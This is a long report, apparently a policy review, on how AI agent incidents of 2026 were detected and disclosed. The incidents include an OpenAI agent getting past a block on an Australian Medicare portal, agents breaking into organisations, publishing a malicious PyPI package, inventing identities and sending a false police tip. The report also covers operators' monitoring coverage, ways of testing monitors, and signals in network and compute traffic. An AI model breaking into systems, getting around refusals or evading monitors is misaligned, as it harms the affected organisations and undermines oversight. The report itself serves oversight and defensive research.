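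The traces at Vanderbilt show why a high number of requests isn't enough to identify AI agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a public statistics page that recorded tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news address. A faulty web crawler, a program that copies pages automatically, could have made those requests. But the log also contained the agents' queries about FBI crime data. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer and former congressional aide, connected these queries to agents that had been collecting access keys people had left exposed and using the keys to query an FBI statistics site. The site's data was meant for the public, and the researchers stressed that the agents had not hacked a private FBI database.

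The evidence for the smaller sites is much thinner. Between May and July, agents left each other links in close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had built for a high-school course. Much of what Swarmchasers found has no independent confirmation, and Axios says most of the new sites had not yet been traced to any company. Press accounts of the searches give no false-alarm rate, so there is no way to tell how many suspicious pages turned out to be the work of people.

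Searches for known phrases are also limited to finding more of the same agents. They would miss a model from another developer, working on other tasks, because it would leave different names and questions. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there". A standing collection of user reports, such as the Loss of Control Observatory, is one way to look for agents whose behaviour nobody knows yet.

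### The Medicare portal

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a standalone website where researchers can look up aggregated statistics. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was using it to answer a question about public spending on medicine. The agent began with ordinary requests, then found a way around a block on some of the information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence that it accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

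The portal's refusals show that the agent encountered a limit, but no one in government noticed when the agent got past it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI also didn't notice the activity until mid-August, when the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review earlier training and test runs.

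On 10 September OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security authority, on 15 September and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Albanese announced the breach two days later. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the agency also waited 11 days after reading the email before asking for details.

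### What OpenAI told the parliamentary hearing

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October, where he apologised and gave two reasons for the late notice. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. When a member asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he said that staff had seen it as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

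The second reason does not fit the email very well. A public inbox is an odd way to reach an agency's security specialists, and the message took another four days to get from the agency to the Signals Directorate. It seems more likely that OpenAI had no established contact at Services Australia and used the address it could find.

Both reasons apply only to the four weeks after OpenAI found the breach. The agent's activity had already gone unnoticed for about eight weeks because nobody was looking. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they should not. He credited this with a much faster warning the week before, when OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The faster notification is encouraging, but an agent still got into another government's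 systems after OpenAI had added safeguards.

Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not written. The target of an incident like this one therefore depends on the operator to search its own records. OpenAI's review of its records goes back to November 2025 and covers around 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Information Age reports that the review uses about 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Because the review covers past activity, many of those notices must also have been late.

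Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts since the Hugging Face attack and had found no similar case involving Australian government systems.

### How long each stage took

The notification delay is the time between an incident and the day the affected party learns of it. Better monitoring shortens the part from incident to detection, and the operator can shorten the part from detection to notification by reporting sooner. In the table, detection means the day the operator's own staff recognised the activity.

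| Incident | Event (2026) | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May | About 28 days, if the visits of 21 June mark detection | At least 80 days; the host had heard nothing by 9 September | At least 108 days |
| Three companies (Google's Gemini) | May | No separate figure | No separate figure | About four months until Google confirmed it |
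| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | About eight weeks | About four weeks | 84 days |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | Nine days | Same day | Nine days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 72 days | No date given | At least 72 days |
| New South Wales government (OpenAI) | Around the start of October | No separate figure | No separate figure | Within 48 hours |

The Google and Anthropic figures are less reliable than the Medicare dates because they come from an opinion article in TechRadar by the Mitiga executive. The executive writes that Google took roughly four months to "confirm" that Gemini had breached three companies in May. This could be a monitoring failure, if Google needed four months to discover the breaches, or a disclosure failure, if it knew much earlier and reported them late.

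The Philadelphia figure is clearer because it covers only the time to detection. It places Anthropic's discovery around 28 September. The police received the tip on the day the model sent it, but they could not tell from the tip alone that an AI model had written it or that its contents were invented.

Late discovery appears to be common. Cyber-security experts interviewed for The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* complained that developers could not see what their agents were doing. In many of the reported cases, according to the article, the companies seemed not to know until later. CNA reported in November that developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

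### Notify at once, or investigate first?

Developers have some good reasons to investigate before they notify anyone. A first look at the logs can be wrong, and a false warning wastes the recipient's time. When Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he named three other Australian sites that the agents might have visited, and Marles said those visits appeared to be entirely normal. If OpenAI had sent urgent warnings about all four sites in August, three would apparently have been false alarms. The number of warnings could also become unmanageable. The Straits Times cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, most of which presumably harmed no one.

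But a developer also needs the target's logs to complete the investigation, and the target may delete those on a schedule. The weeks OpenAI spent establishing the facts therefore put some of the evidence at risk. TechRadar points out that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. The Signals Directorate learned of the Medicare breach 89 days after it happened, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on day 96. If the portal kept its logs for 90 days, its record of 18 June was a day from deletion when the directorate learned of the breach, and had been deleted by the time Services Australia asked for details.

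The extra weeks before OpenAI's email do not seem to have produced much that the agency needed. The email said how the agent had got in and named an affected page and a report, most of which OpenAI probably knew soon after it found the activity. Its information was also still incomplete. By the October hearing, the number of Australian government sites involved had risen to at least five, though the later hack in New South Wales may account for part of the increase.

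A short first notice, marked as provisional and corrected later, would meet most of the developers' objections. It could give the date, the system, what the agent appears to have done and a contact, along with a request to preserve logs. To limit the number of notices, a developer could send one only when an agent seems to have got past a refusal, used someone else's credentials or changed something. The Medicare breach would have met that test on the first day, and so would the wiki posts. Kwon now accepts the principle and told the committee that it is "better to inform even with partial information". Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would notify the Australian authorities within days or sooner. OpenAI's warning to New South Wales shows that this is practicable, and the proposed SAFE exchange would set deadlines for it.

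The Medicare dates also show that prompt notice helps little when detection is slow. If OpenAI had notified Australia on the day it found the breach, Australia would still have learned of it about eight weeks late.

The developer may not be able to reach anyone at a small website. Reuters could not contact DSEwiki's operator, and the owners of several other obscure sites did not reply to its messages. Leitner, who hosts six of the wikis, answered, so contacting the hosting company may work better. If nobody answers, the developer could publish a list of affected sites. Such a list would also have spared the volunteers much of their searching.

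## Monitoring by the organisations that run the agents

Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI went back through its own logs. An operator can usually recognise unauthorised activity before anyone else, but only if it keeps logs and someone reads and acts on them.

### From log entry to warning

Suppose an agent that should be working offline connects to an outside website. The operator's software records the connection in a transcript, which is the record of what the agent read, wrote and did during one run. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads the transcript and flags the connection. A human reviewer then judges whether the flag is correct. If it is, the reviewer alerts someone who can stop the run, and the operator tells the website's owner.

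A live monitor checks each action as the agent attempts it and can block it. An offline monitor checks stored transcripts minutes or months later. This is too late to prevent anything, but it covers the whole run, and investigators can repeat the search when they learn of a new pattern. Anthropic lists the two as separate layers of defence in its risk assessment. Until this summer, the company relied mostly on offline monitoring for its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new live monitor that looks for models trying to leave a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version during training, because training could otherwise teach a model to evade the monitor.

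Logging and reviewing everything agents do is expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to log every reasoning step and tool call of its agents, and that several companies would still hold different parts of the record. Live screening also requires more computing. Anthropic's filters for banned content once added 23% to the computing a model needed. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on the small share that looked risky. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend that businesses take a similar approach and monitor most heavily the agents that could do the most damage. That is sensible, but it depends on ranking the risks correctly, and OpenAI had applied less of this monitoring to its hacking tests than to its staff's coding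 agents.

Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged. These were chats with people, but an agent's logs could fail in the same way. Anthropic could fill the gap because it still had the raw transcripts. It used a model to check every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

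Human reviewers also make mistakes, and not only because of their workload. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as those a model can pass only by cheating. It says reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

Escalation failed at OpenAI in June, when staff understood an alert and let the test continue. There may have been other failures. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to OpenAI that no company document had confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests.

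The last step, telling outsiders, has had the fewest settled rules. After the wiki story broke, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers further disclosures. Published lists of incidents help researchers, but an affected website still needs to be warned directly.

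### How much the companies monitor

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report gives figures for the company's internal monitoring. rud.is (2026), a blog post that examines the report from a security perspective, reproduces them. The share of traffic that Anthropic checks varies greatly by type.

| Anthropic's internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning from common agent software | The model's output | All |
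| Extended reasoning with signs of tool use | The model's output | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The chance that the monitor reads any of the tool calls in a single run depends on how Anthropic draws the sample. If it picks each call independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of ten high-impact calls. If only one of those calls is harmful, the chance that the monitor reads it is 25%. For an agent in the 0.2% category that makes 100 calls, there is about an 82% chance that the monitor reads none of them.

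Roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the monitor that reads both prompts and outputs. This is more than expected from the 25% sample, probably because each prompt repeats much of the conversation so far. A check on a late step therefore also covers earlier steps, but with a delay.

A further automated stage removes likely false alarms and sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers, few enough to read carefully. The low count could mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the filter discards too much. The blog post adds that the monitoring does not cover all agent use and that there are simple ways to disable it, which Anthropic describes only in an unredacted version.

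At the end of August, Anthropic said it had expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents, so some of these shares may have risen. It also said its earlier work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside testing companies, where it had generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this result is less impressive than it sounds.

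### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

In the British institute's July tests, a later review found much that live alerts had missed. The alert about the anonymity network led staff to a single run and a malicious code change. Nothing had alerted them to the messages that agents sent to real people, or to the invented identities. Staff found the other nine runs by reviewing all 122 with automated transcript scans and expert reading.

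The alert therefore depended on one agent's choice of network. If that agent had used an ordinary connection, the activity might have continued until a maintainer or another outsider complained. AISI is now adding monitoring of each evaluation as it runs and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI notified GitHub before publishing its account on 4 August, so at most ten days passed between the agent's first unsanctioned action and that notice. The two organisations then removed what the agent had left behind.

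Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but the cases were spread very unevenly across models. Nine came from Mythos 5's 43 runs and one from GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs. The ten cases were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the later cases might not have happened if staff had caught the earliest one.

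Eurasia Review rightly warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate for released products, because the institute's tests were deliberately permissive.

### Anthropic searches its old tests

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face two days earlier, Anthropic began checking on 23 July whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Reviewers found suspicious transcripts on the first day, and the company stopped all its hacking tests. By Friday 24 July, they had identified break-ins at three organisations, the earliest dating to April. Anthropic sent notices on Monday 27 July.

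The break-ins involved six runs, four of them against the same organisation, which probably explains why some press accounts speak of six incidents. In those four runs, the agents obtained passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another case, an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of Python code. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, which the agent then broke into. In the remaining case, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

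Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. The registry's automatic checks had removed the package, but they scan for malicious code and do not identify its author. Anthropic learned of the upload from its own transcripts.

Those transcripts were fairly easy to understand once somebody looked. In all four runs against the first organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and carried on. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring of the logs would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The earliest victim waited about three months for a warning, but at most three days of that came after Anthropic had identified the break-in. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about four weeks to go from identification to warning. Anthropic's quick notices suggest that an operator can warn people before it finishes investigating.

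The search also missed a set of transcripts that staff had wrongly left out because they did not know those runs had internet access. They found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR to review. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic (2026) then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again.

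Anthropic's rate, about one run in 23,500, is far below AISI's, but the difference is weak evidence of which organisation's agents behave better because the two counted different things. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations across a huge range of tests, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in one unusually permissive exercise.

### Tens of thousands of what?

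Counting is an even bigger problem with the largest reported figure. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 26 September, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure came from unnamed sources. An incident here meant a case where a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic.

The cases described in the sources range from models escaping test environments and hijacking websites to models creating message boards and prompting themselves. They include both failed and successful attempts, in tests and in real use. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make its model misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

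Mills notes that small rates can produce numbers this large because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of a set of runs designed so that the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 20,000 attempts would take about 1.3 million runs. Ordinary tests should produce fewer attempts per run, so the total probably covers several kinds of behaviour across a very large amount of activity.

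It is also unclear what counts as one incident. AISI's exercise could be counted as one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The attack on Hugging Face was one break-in, but about 700 agents took part, and each has its own transcript. If the companies were counting flagged transcripts, a few large events could produce thousands of cases.

Other outlets repeated the figure without adding evidence, and sometimes changed its meaning. Mills wrote that the incidents happened in internal testing and the real world. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* described the real-world setting as "real-world evaluations", which would exclude ordinary use.

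The figure is best understood as the size of the companies' review queue, and it does not measure how many people or organisations agents have harmed. The companies have flagged far more behaviour than they have explained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said much the same when he blamed slow disclosure partly on "petabytes of agent activity logs", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

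### Testing the monitors

Outsiders would learn more from figures on how well the monitoring works. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can currently assess this. GovAI knows of no other developer that has published anything about its offline monitoring.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. GovAI asks developers to publish four results:

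- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of use
- the share of synthetic attacks that get through every automated stage to a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

Losses compound across the stages of monitoring. Suppose a company monitors half of its agents' activity, and 1,000 runs are harmful. The monitors would cover 500 of them. If the automated stages send 80% of these to reviewers, and the reviewers escalate three-quarters of the 400 they receive, the company acts on 300. It could truthfully report an 80% success rate for its automated system while failing to act on 70% of the harmful runs.

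Anthropic's August figures partly meet the request on coverage. GovAI's complaint about Anthropic is that the company reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack, but a later filter may discard the flag before anyone sees it. Such losses could occur at the filter that reduces Anthropic's flags to 50 a week.

OpenAI's comparison with employee reports has a different weakness, because employees may notice only blatant misbehaviour. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, 20 of them blatantly, and employees report ten of those 20. A monitor that catches all 20 blatant runs and none of the other 80 will agree with every employee report, yet its detection rate is only 20%. The comparison can expose a bad monitor that misses even what busy employees notice, but it cannot show that a monitor is good. Anthropic's second scan has a similar limitation, because finding four known incidents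 again is easier than finding an unfamiliar one.

Synthetic attacks avoid this problem only if they resemble real ones, and GovAI also asks companies to ensure that they do. The incidents of 2026 should help, because operators can now test their monitors on real transcripts. They would still need invented cases for behaviour that no agent has yet shown.

### Detection in time to intervene

A monitor can also detect harmful behaviour too late to stop it. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests when monitors raise the alarm, using 9,429 transcripts of coding agents. In some transcripts, the agent's behaviour turns harmful at a step that reviewers have marked. The main measure, the early intervention rate, is the share of detected harmful runs in which the alarm comes at the harmful step or within the next three steps. The researchers assume that a person or an automatic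 switch needs this long to stop the agent.

One monitor used 847 fixed rules to search for suspicious patterns of code. It flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but its early intervention rate, the share of those flagged runs in which the alarm was timely, was 0.23, no better than the 0.24 expected from random timing. It therefore gave a timely alarm in only about 20% of harmful runs. Over three-quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong. Stopping every run at the first alarm would have prevented the harm in those cases too, but only by reacting to innocent code, and would presumably have stopped many harmless runs for the same reason. Monitors that interpret what an agent is doing had early intervention rates about four times as high, though no method combined good timing with a high detection rate and few false alarms.

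These results probably apply only partly to real agents. AI models wrote the transcripts, which average fewer than 13 steps and are tidier than real logs. A real agent may work for hours, and its harmful step may be harder to locate than one that researchers planted.

To use the three-step window, somebody must also be able to stop the agent promptly. On 20 September one of OpenAI's internal models contacted an outside service during training without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

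## Traces in cloud accounts, computing use and network traffic

When an operator misses what its agent is doing, other companies may still have records of some of it. These companies include cloud providers; inference providers, which run AI models on their own computers and answer requests over a network; and employers, whose IT departments can see which services the programs on staff laptops connect to. All of them rarely know what the operator permitted, so they have to judge from patterns of activity whether the agent's actions were authorised.

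In *Signals in the Noise*, published on 23 June 2026, Bollinger, Aboserie and three colleagues tried to identify patterns that would reveal an uncontrolled agent. They carried out the study through the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. Over twelve weeks they reviewed published work and interviewed 14 specialists, including security engineers, people who build AI products, and investigators who track weapons programmes through public sources.

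### Twelve traces and their ratings

The researchers rated each trace on how reliably an analyst could detect it today, mostly from public sources (feasibility), and how strongly it would point to a real case (value).

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, posted by users, of manipulative or disobedient AI behaviour | High | High |
| Output far more thorough than the task needs, or great skill spent on a trivial aim | High | High |
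| Network traffic to inference providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections, or copies spreading between computers | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories, including leaked keys and signs of unapproved AI tools | High | Medium |
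| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| A software vendor's security record and published component lists | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up infrastructure, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions, such as carrying out a whole attack without outside help | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity, or activity too fast for a person | Medium | Low |

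Only two traces have high ratings in both columns, and both concern what an AI system produces. Timing has the lowest value.

In interviews, three specialists preferred output to timing as a sign of an AI agent. They pointed out that human attackers learned long ago to randomise the timing of their programs, and that a capable agent could do the same or work only during office hours. An agent working through a long task step by step might even work at a human pace without trying to. The specialists thought output was harder to disguise, because people stop when they have what they want, to save effort, and an agent has less reason to stop. One interviewee said that a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program where an agent would disguise all of the code. He would also be suspicious if an attacker with a government's skills chose a trivial target.

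Three opinions are weak evidence for a ranking, and the incidents that have become known since only partly support it. On the German wiki, the content of the agents' edits revealed them, not their pace. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents broke in and apparently opened only five customer datasets, which fits the interviewees' prediction of a lot of skill used for a small aim. But an analyst looking for an intruder that takes far more than it needs would have been looking for the wrong sign.

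Bollinger and colleagues state that they have not validated the framework on real incidents, because nobody had confirmed one. When they published, OpenAI's agents had just spent a month posting on the German wiki, and no outsider had yet recognised them. The break-in at Hugging Face came 18 days after publication. Data for a proper test may stay scarce, because security teams do not usually record whether an attack involved AI. One interviewee explained that knowing this makes no difference to stopping the attack.

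The interviewees also disagreed about detection methods. An AI safety researcher favoured anomaly detection, in which a monitor learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. An AI security engineer who had spent years on such systems said "we never really succeeded at that" and had found that human-written descriptions of known threats worked better.

### The bottleneck at inference providers

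A cyber-security director interviewed for the study said that running a frontier model takes at least eight to sixteen specialised chips, and that some designs need 72 or more. An agent working from a laptop or a small rented server therefore has to send each step of its reasoning to a company with bigger machines and wait for the reply, creating a connection that somebody could record. The director called watching for these connections "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

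The researchers present this as one of their main findings, although that judgement comes from one person and they rate the trace's feasibility as only medium. The physical argument is sound for agents that depend on the largest closed models, but it is less clear who could monitor the traffic. Only the agent's machine, the provider and the networks between them can record the connection. The researchers say that outsiders can monitor this traffic without privileged access, but also that tapping providers' traffic would need different legal authority. In practice, employers, network operators and inference providers can use the signal, but volunteers like those who searched the wikis could not.

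A connection also reveals little by itself. Because so much legitimate software now sends requests to the same providers, the researchers accept that only unusual volume or timing stands out, and they consider timing the least valuable trace. Volume may not help much either. They estimate that a highly active agent could produce five million tokens (fragments of words) of output a day for about $75. Many small businesses presumably spend more than that.

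An agent can also reach a model by more routes than the word "bottleneck" suggests. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists 184 internet hosts and address ranges connected with AI services. Some belong to the leading developers, and others to companies that host openly available models or resell access to many models. Monitoring only the leading developers' addresses would miss an agent that used a reseller. An agent with access to powerful machines might not need a provider, since it could run an openly available model on them, as Hugging Face did to analyse its attack logs.

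The intruders in the July attack ran on OpenAI's own models, so their reasoning presumably never passed through a commercial provider. Anyone watching for requests to such providers would have missed them.

The claim is more convincing if the inference provider does the monitoring. It can link requests to an account and read their content, which a network operator cannot do with encrypted traffic. But Bollinger and colleagues note that customers can get access under a pseudonym and that some providers let businesses switch off logging of prompts and replies.

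### Four ways of running an agent

How much anyone can see depends on where the agent's model and tools run. The study compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Where the model and tools run | Who holds the detailed records | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-hosted agent | In cloud systems that the organisation manages, with a model from a commercial provider | The organisation and the model provider | Mistakes, such as an exposed dashboard or log file |
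| Agent inside business software | In a product that one vendor supplies to many clients | The vendor; each client sees a filtered view of its own activity | The vendor's general security and any published list of software components |
| Hybrid agent | Tools on the user's machine, model at a provider | The user and the provider, each with one part | Connections to the provider, for anyone who can observe the network |
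| Fully local agent | Everything on the operator's own machine | The operator | Almost nothing, apart from flawed code or leaked data in public places |

Suppose an agent that pays a firm's invoices starts writing to suppliers without permission. If the firm hosts the agent in the cloud, it can find the messages in its tool logs and compare them with the agent's instructions. If the agent is part of an accounting package, the firm may see that messages were sent, but the vendor holds the record of why the agent sent them. With a hybrid agent, the employee's laptop has the commands and files while the provider has the prompts, and an investigator needs both. If the agent is fully local, a supplier's complaint may be the only outside evidence.

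The accounting package is the most worrying of these cases for a monitoring network. The same agent may serve hundreds of clients, so one fault could affect them all. Only the vendor can see the pattern across clients, and according to the study, the vendor has no obligation to disclose it.

Only the hybrid agent's routine work leaves a trace that outsiders might observe. Outsiders can detect cloud-hosted agents only if somebody has made a mistake.

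### Training runs split between accounts

Cloud providers can also look for unusually large computing jobs. Some AI rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set number of calculations. A developer could try to stay under the limit by dividing the training between accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit.

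Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect it mostly with records they already keep. Their method assumes that:

- fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model
- providers record each job's hardware, duration, energy use and data traffic, but not the customer's code or data
- providers know who each customer is
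- providers share the main facts about large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using identifiers in place of names
- developers want to finish training within about 18 months

The provider first labels each job by comparing three quantities with thresholds: the total number of calculations, the number per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three thresholds or if the customer declares it to be training. A job that exceeds only one or two thresholds counts as "potentially training", and the provider clears all other jobs.

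For each customer, whoever holds the pooled records then adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another. They also add up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged large amounts of data, because machines training one model together must keep sending each other updates. A final check combines both kinds of job. If the total or the rate of calculation exceeds the limit, an inspector looks at the customer.

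For example, suppose the limit is 10²⁶ calculations, the figure in a 2023 US executive order. A customer runs 20 successive jobs of 5 × 10²⁴ calculations each, spread across three providers. No provider hosts more than seven of the jobs, so none sees more than 35% of the limit. But Seferis and Fist suggest a lower threshold of 10²⁴ for labelling single jobs. All 20 jobs would therefore be flagged, and their total reaches the limit.

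The example depends on pooling data from several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes detection within a single provider as relatively straightforward, but finds significant challenges in combining data across providers.

Seferis and Fist did not simulate their method or try it on real records, so nobody knows its detection or false-alarm rates. They argue for it by working through the ways a customer might cheat. Their best argument is that a customer can surround a training run with fake traffic but cannot remove the calculations that training requires, so the run will still cross the thresholds.

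Large harmless jobs, such as weather simulations and services that answer chatbot requests, will also cross these thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept this because they would rather inspect a job needlessly than miss a dangerous one, and they expect only a few companies to be affected. That may be too optimistic. According to industry projections cited by Bollinger and colleagues, inference, the everyday running of finished models, will account for about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, so many large jobs are likely to need sorting.

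*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool the provider hosting it. The thresholds are so low that a disguised run would probably still be flagged, but an inspector might be unable to tell it from the harmless jobs. Energy use is of some help in telling them apart. Training includes a backward pass, the step that works out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as many calculations as producing an answer and therefore uses more energy.

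*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that looks for AI training in a data centre's electricity consumption. The researchers set its threshold so that 1% of simulated harmless power traces would trigger a false alarm. An inspector would have to set the threshold using real data, either from traces known to contain no training or from substitutes generated from the traces under inspection.

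Seferis and Fist concede that their method could fail if separate groups of machines could train a frontier model while exchanging almost no data, because nothing would then link the jobs. They thought this unlikely because the experiments they knew of had cut communication about 500-fold only on a small scale, with four servers of eight chips each and models of at most a billion parameters. It now seems more plausible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and says that developers could lengthen the interval. It concludes that such techniques make splitting a training run significantly more feasible, though nobody knows how likely anyone is to try it.

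Even a perfect version would be of limited use against the kind of agent seen in 2026. None of the known incidents involved an agent training a frontier model. If an agent escaped its developer, the more immediate worry would be a copy that runs without training a new model. A copy running on sixteen chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ calculations a second (roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100), would take about two years to reach even the lower threshold of 10²⁴. Finding it would depend more on billing and identity records.

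### Checking who the customer is

Seferis and Fist's method adds up each customer's jobs. If a developer opens accounts under several names and nobody connects them, the method totals each account separately. An agent that rented computing under an invented name would pose the same problem, and agents did invent identities in the British institute's tests.

Seferis and Fist write that providers are already required to verify their customers' identities, but they cite no law that requires it. The data they list include names, billing addresses, card details, internet addresses and device identifiers. These may show only that an account can pay, not who controls it.

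US law was less settled than they imply. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. The revoked order had also set the 10²⁶ reporting threshold. At that point, American providers had no general legal duty to carry out the identity checks that the method needs.

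Identity checks would also have missed an important part of the July attack. The agents worked from the sandbox of a Modal customer whose account was presumably genuine, so a check at sign-up would have found nothing wrong. Providers also need to notice when an established account starts behaving differently, which again raises the problem of telling an agent from ordinary software.

### Combining weak signals on one machine

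A November 2026 experiment shows how hard that problem is on a single computer. Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for AI agents on company Windows machines. They designed it to find tools that staff use without approval, not agents that have escaped human control.

An agent typically connects to a remote service and runs commands on the machine, but so do software installers and many administrators' scripts. Canale and Soulis call a harmless program that behaves exactly like an agent its "behavioural twin". To tell the two apart, their detector also checks which service the program connects to. It combines this with evidence from settings, installed software and the computer's record of programs it has run.

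The detector's test ran 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless tasks on one laptop, five times each. The synthetic agents contacted AI services without getting answers and issued harmless commands. Three of the harmless tasks were behavioural twins, which used the agents' own scripts to contact ordinary services. The others included downloading packages and building software. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector flagged it in at least three of the five runs.

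| Detector | Agents flagged, out of 12 | Harmless tasks flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour only, in common script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour only, in any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

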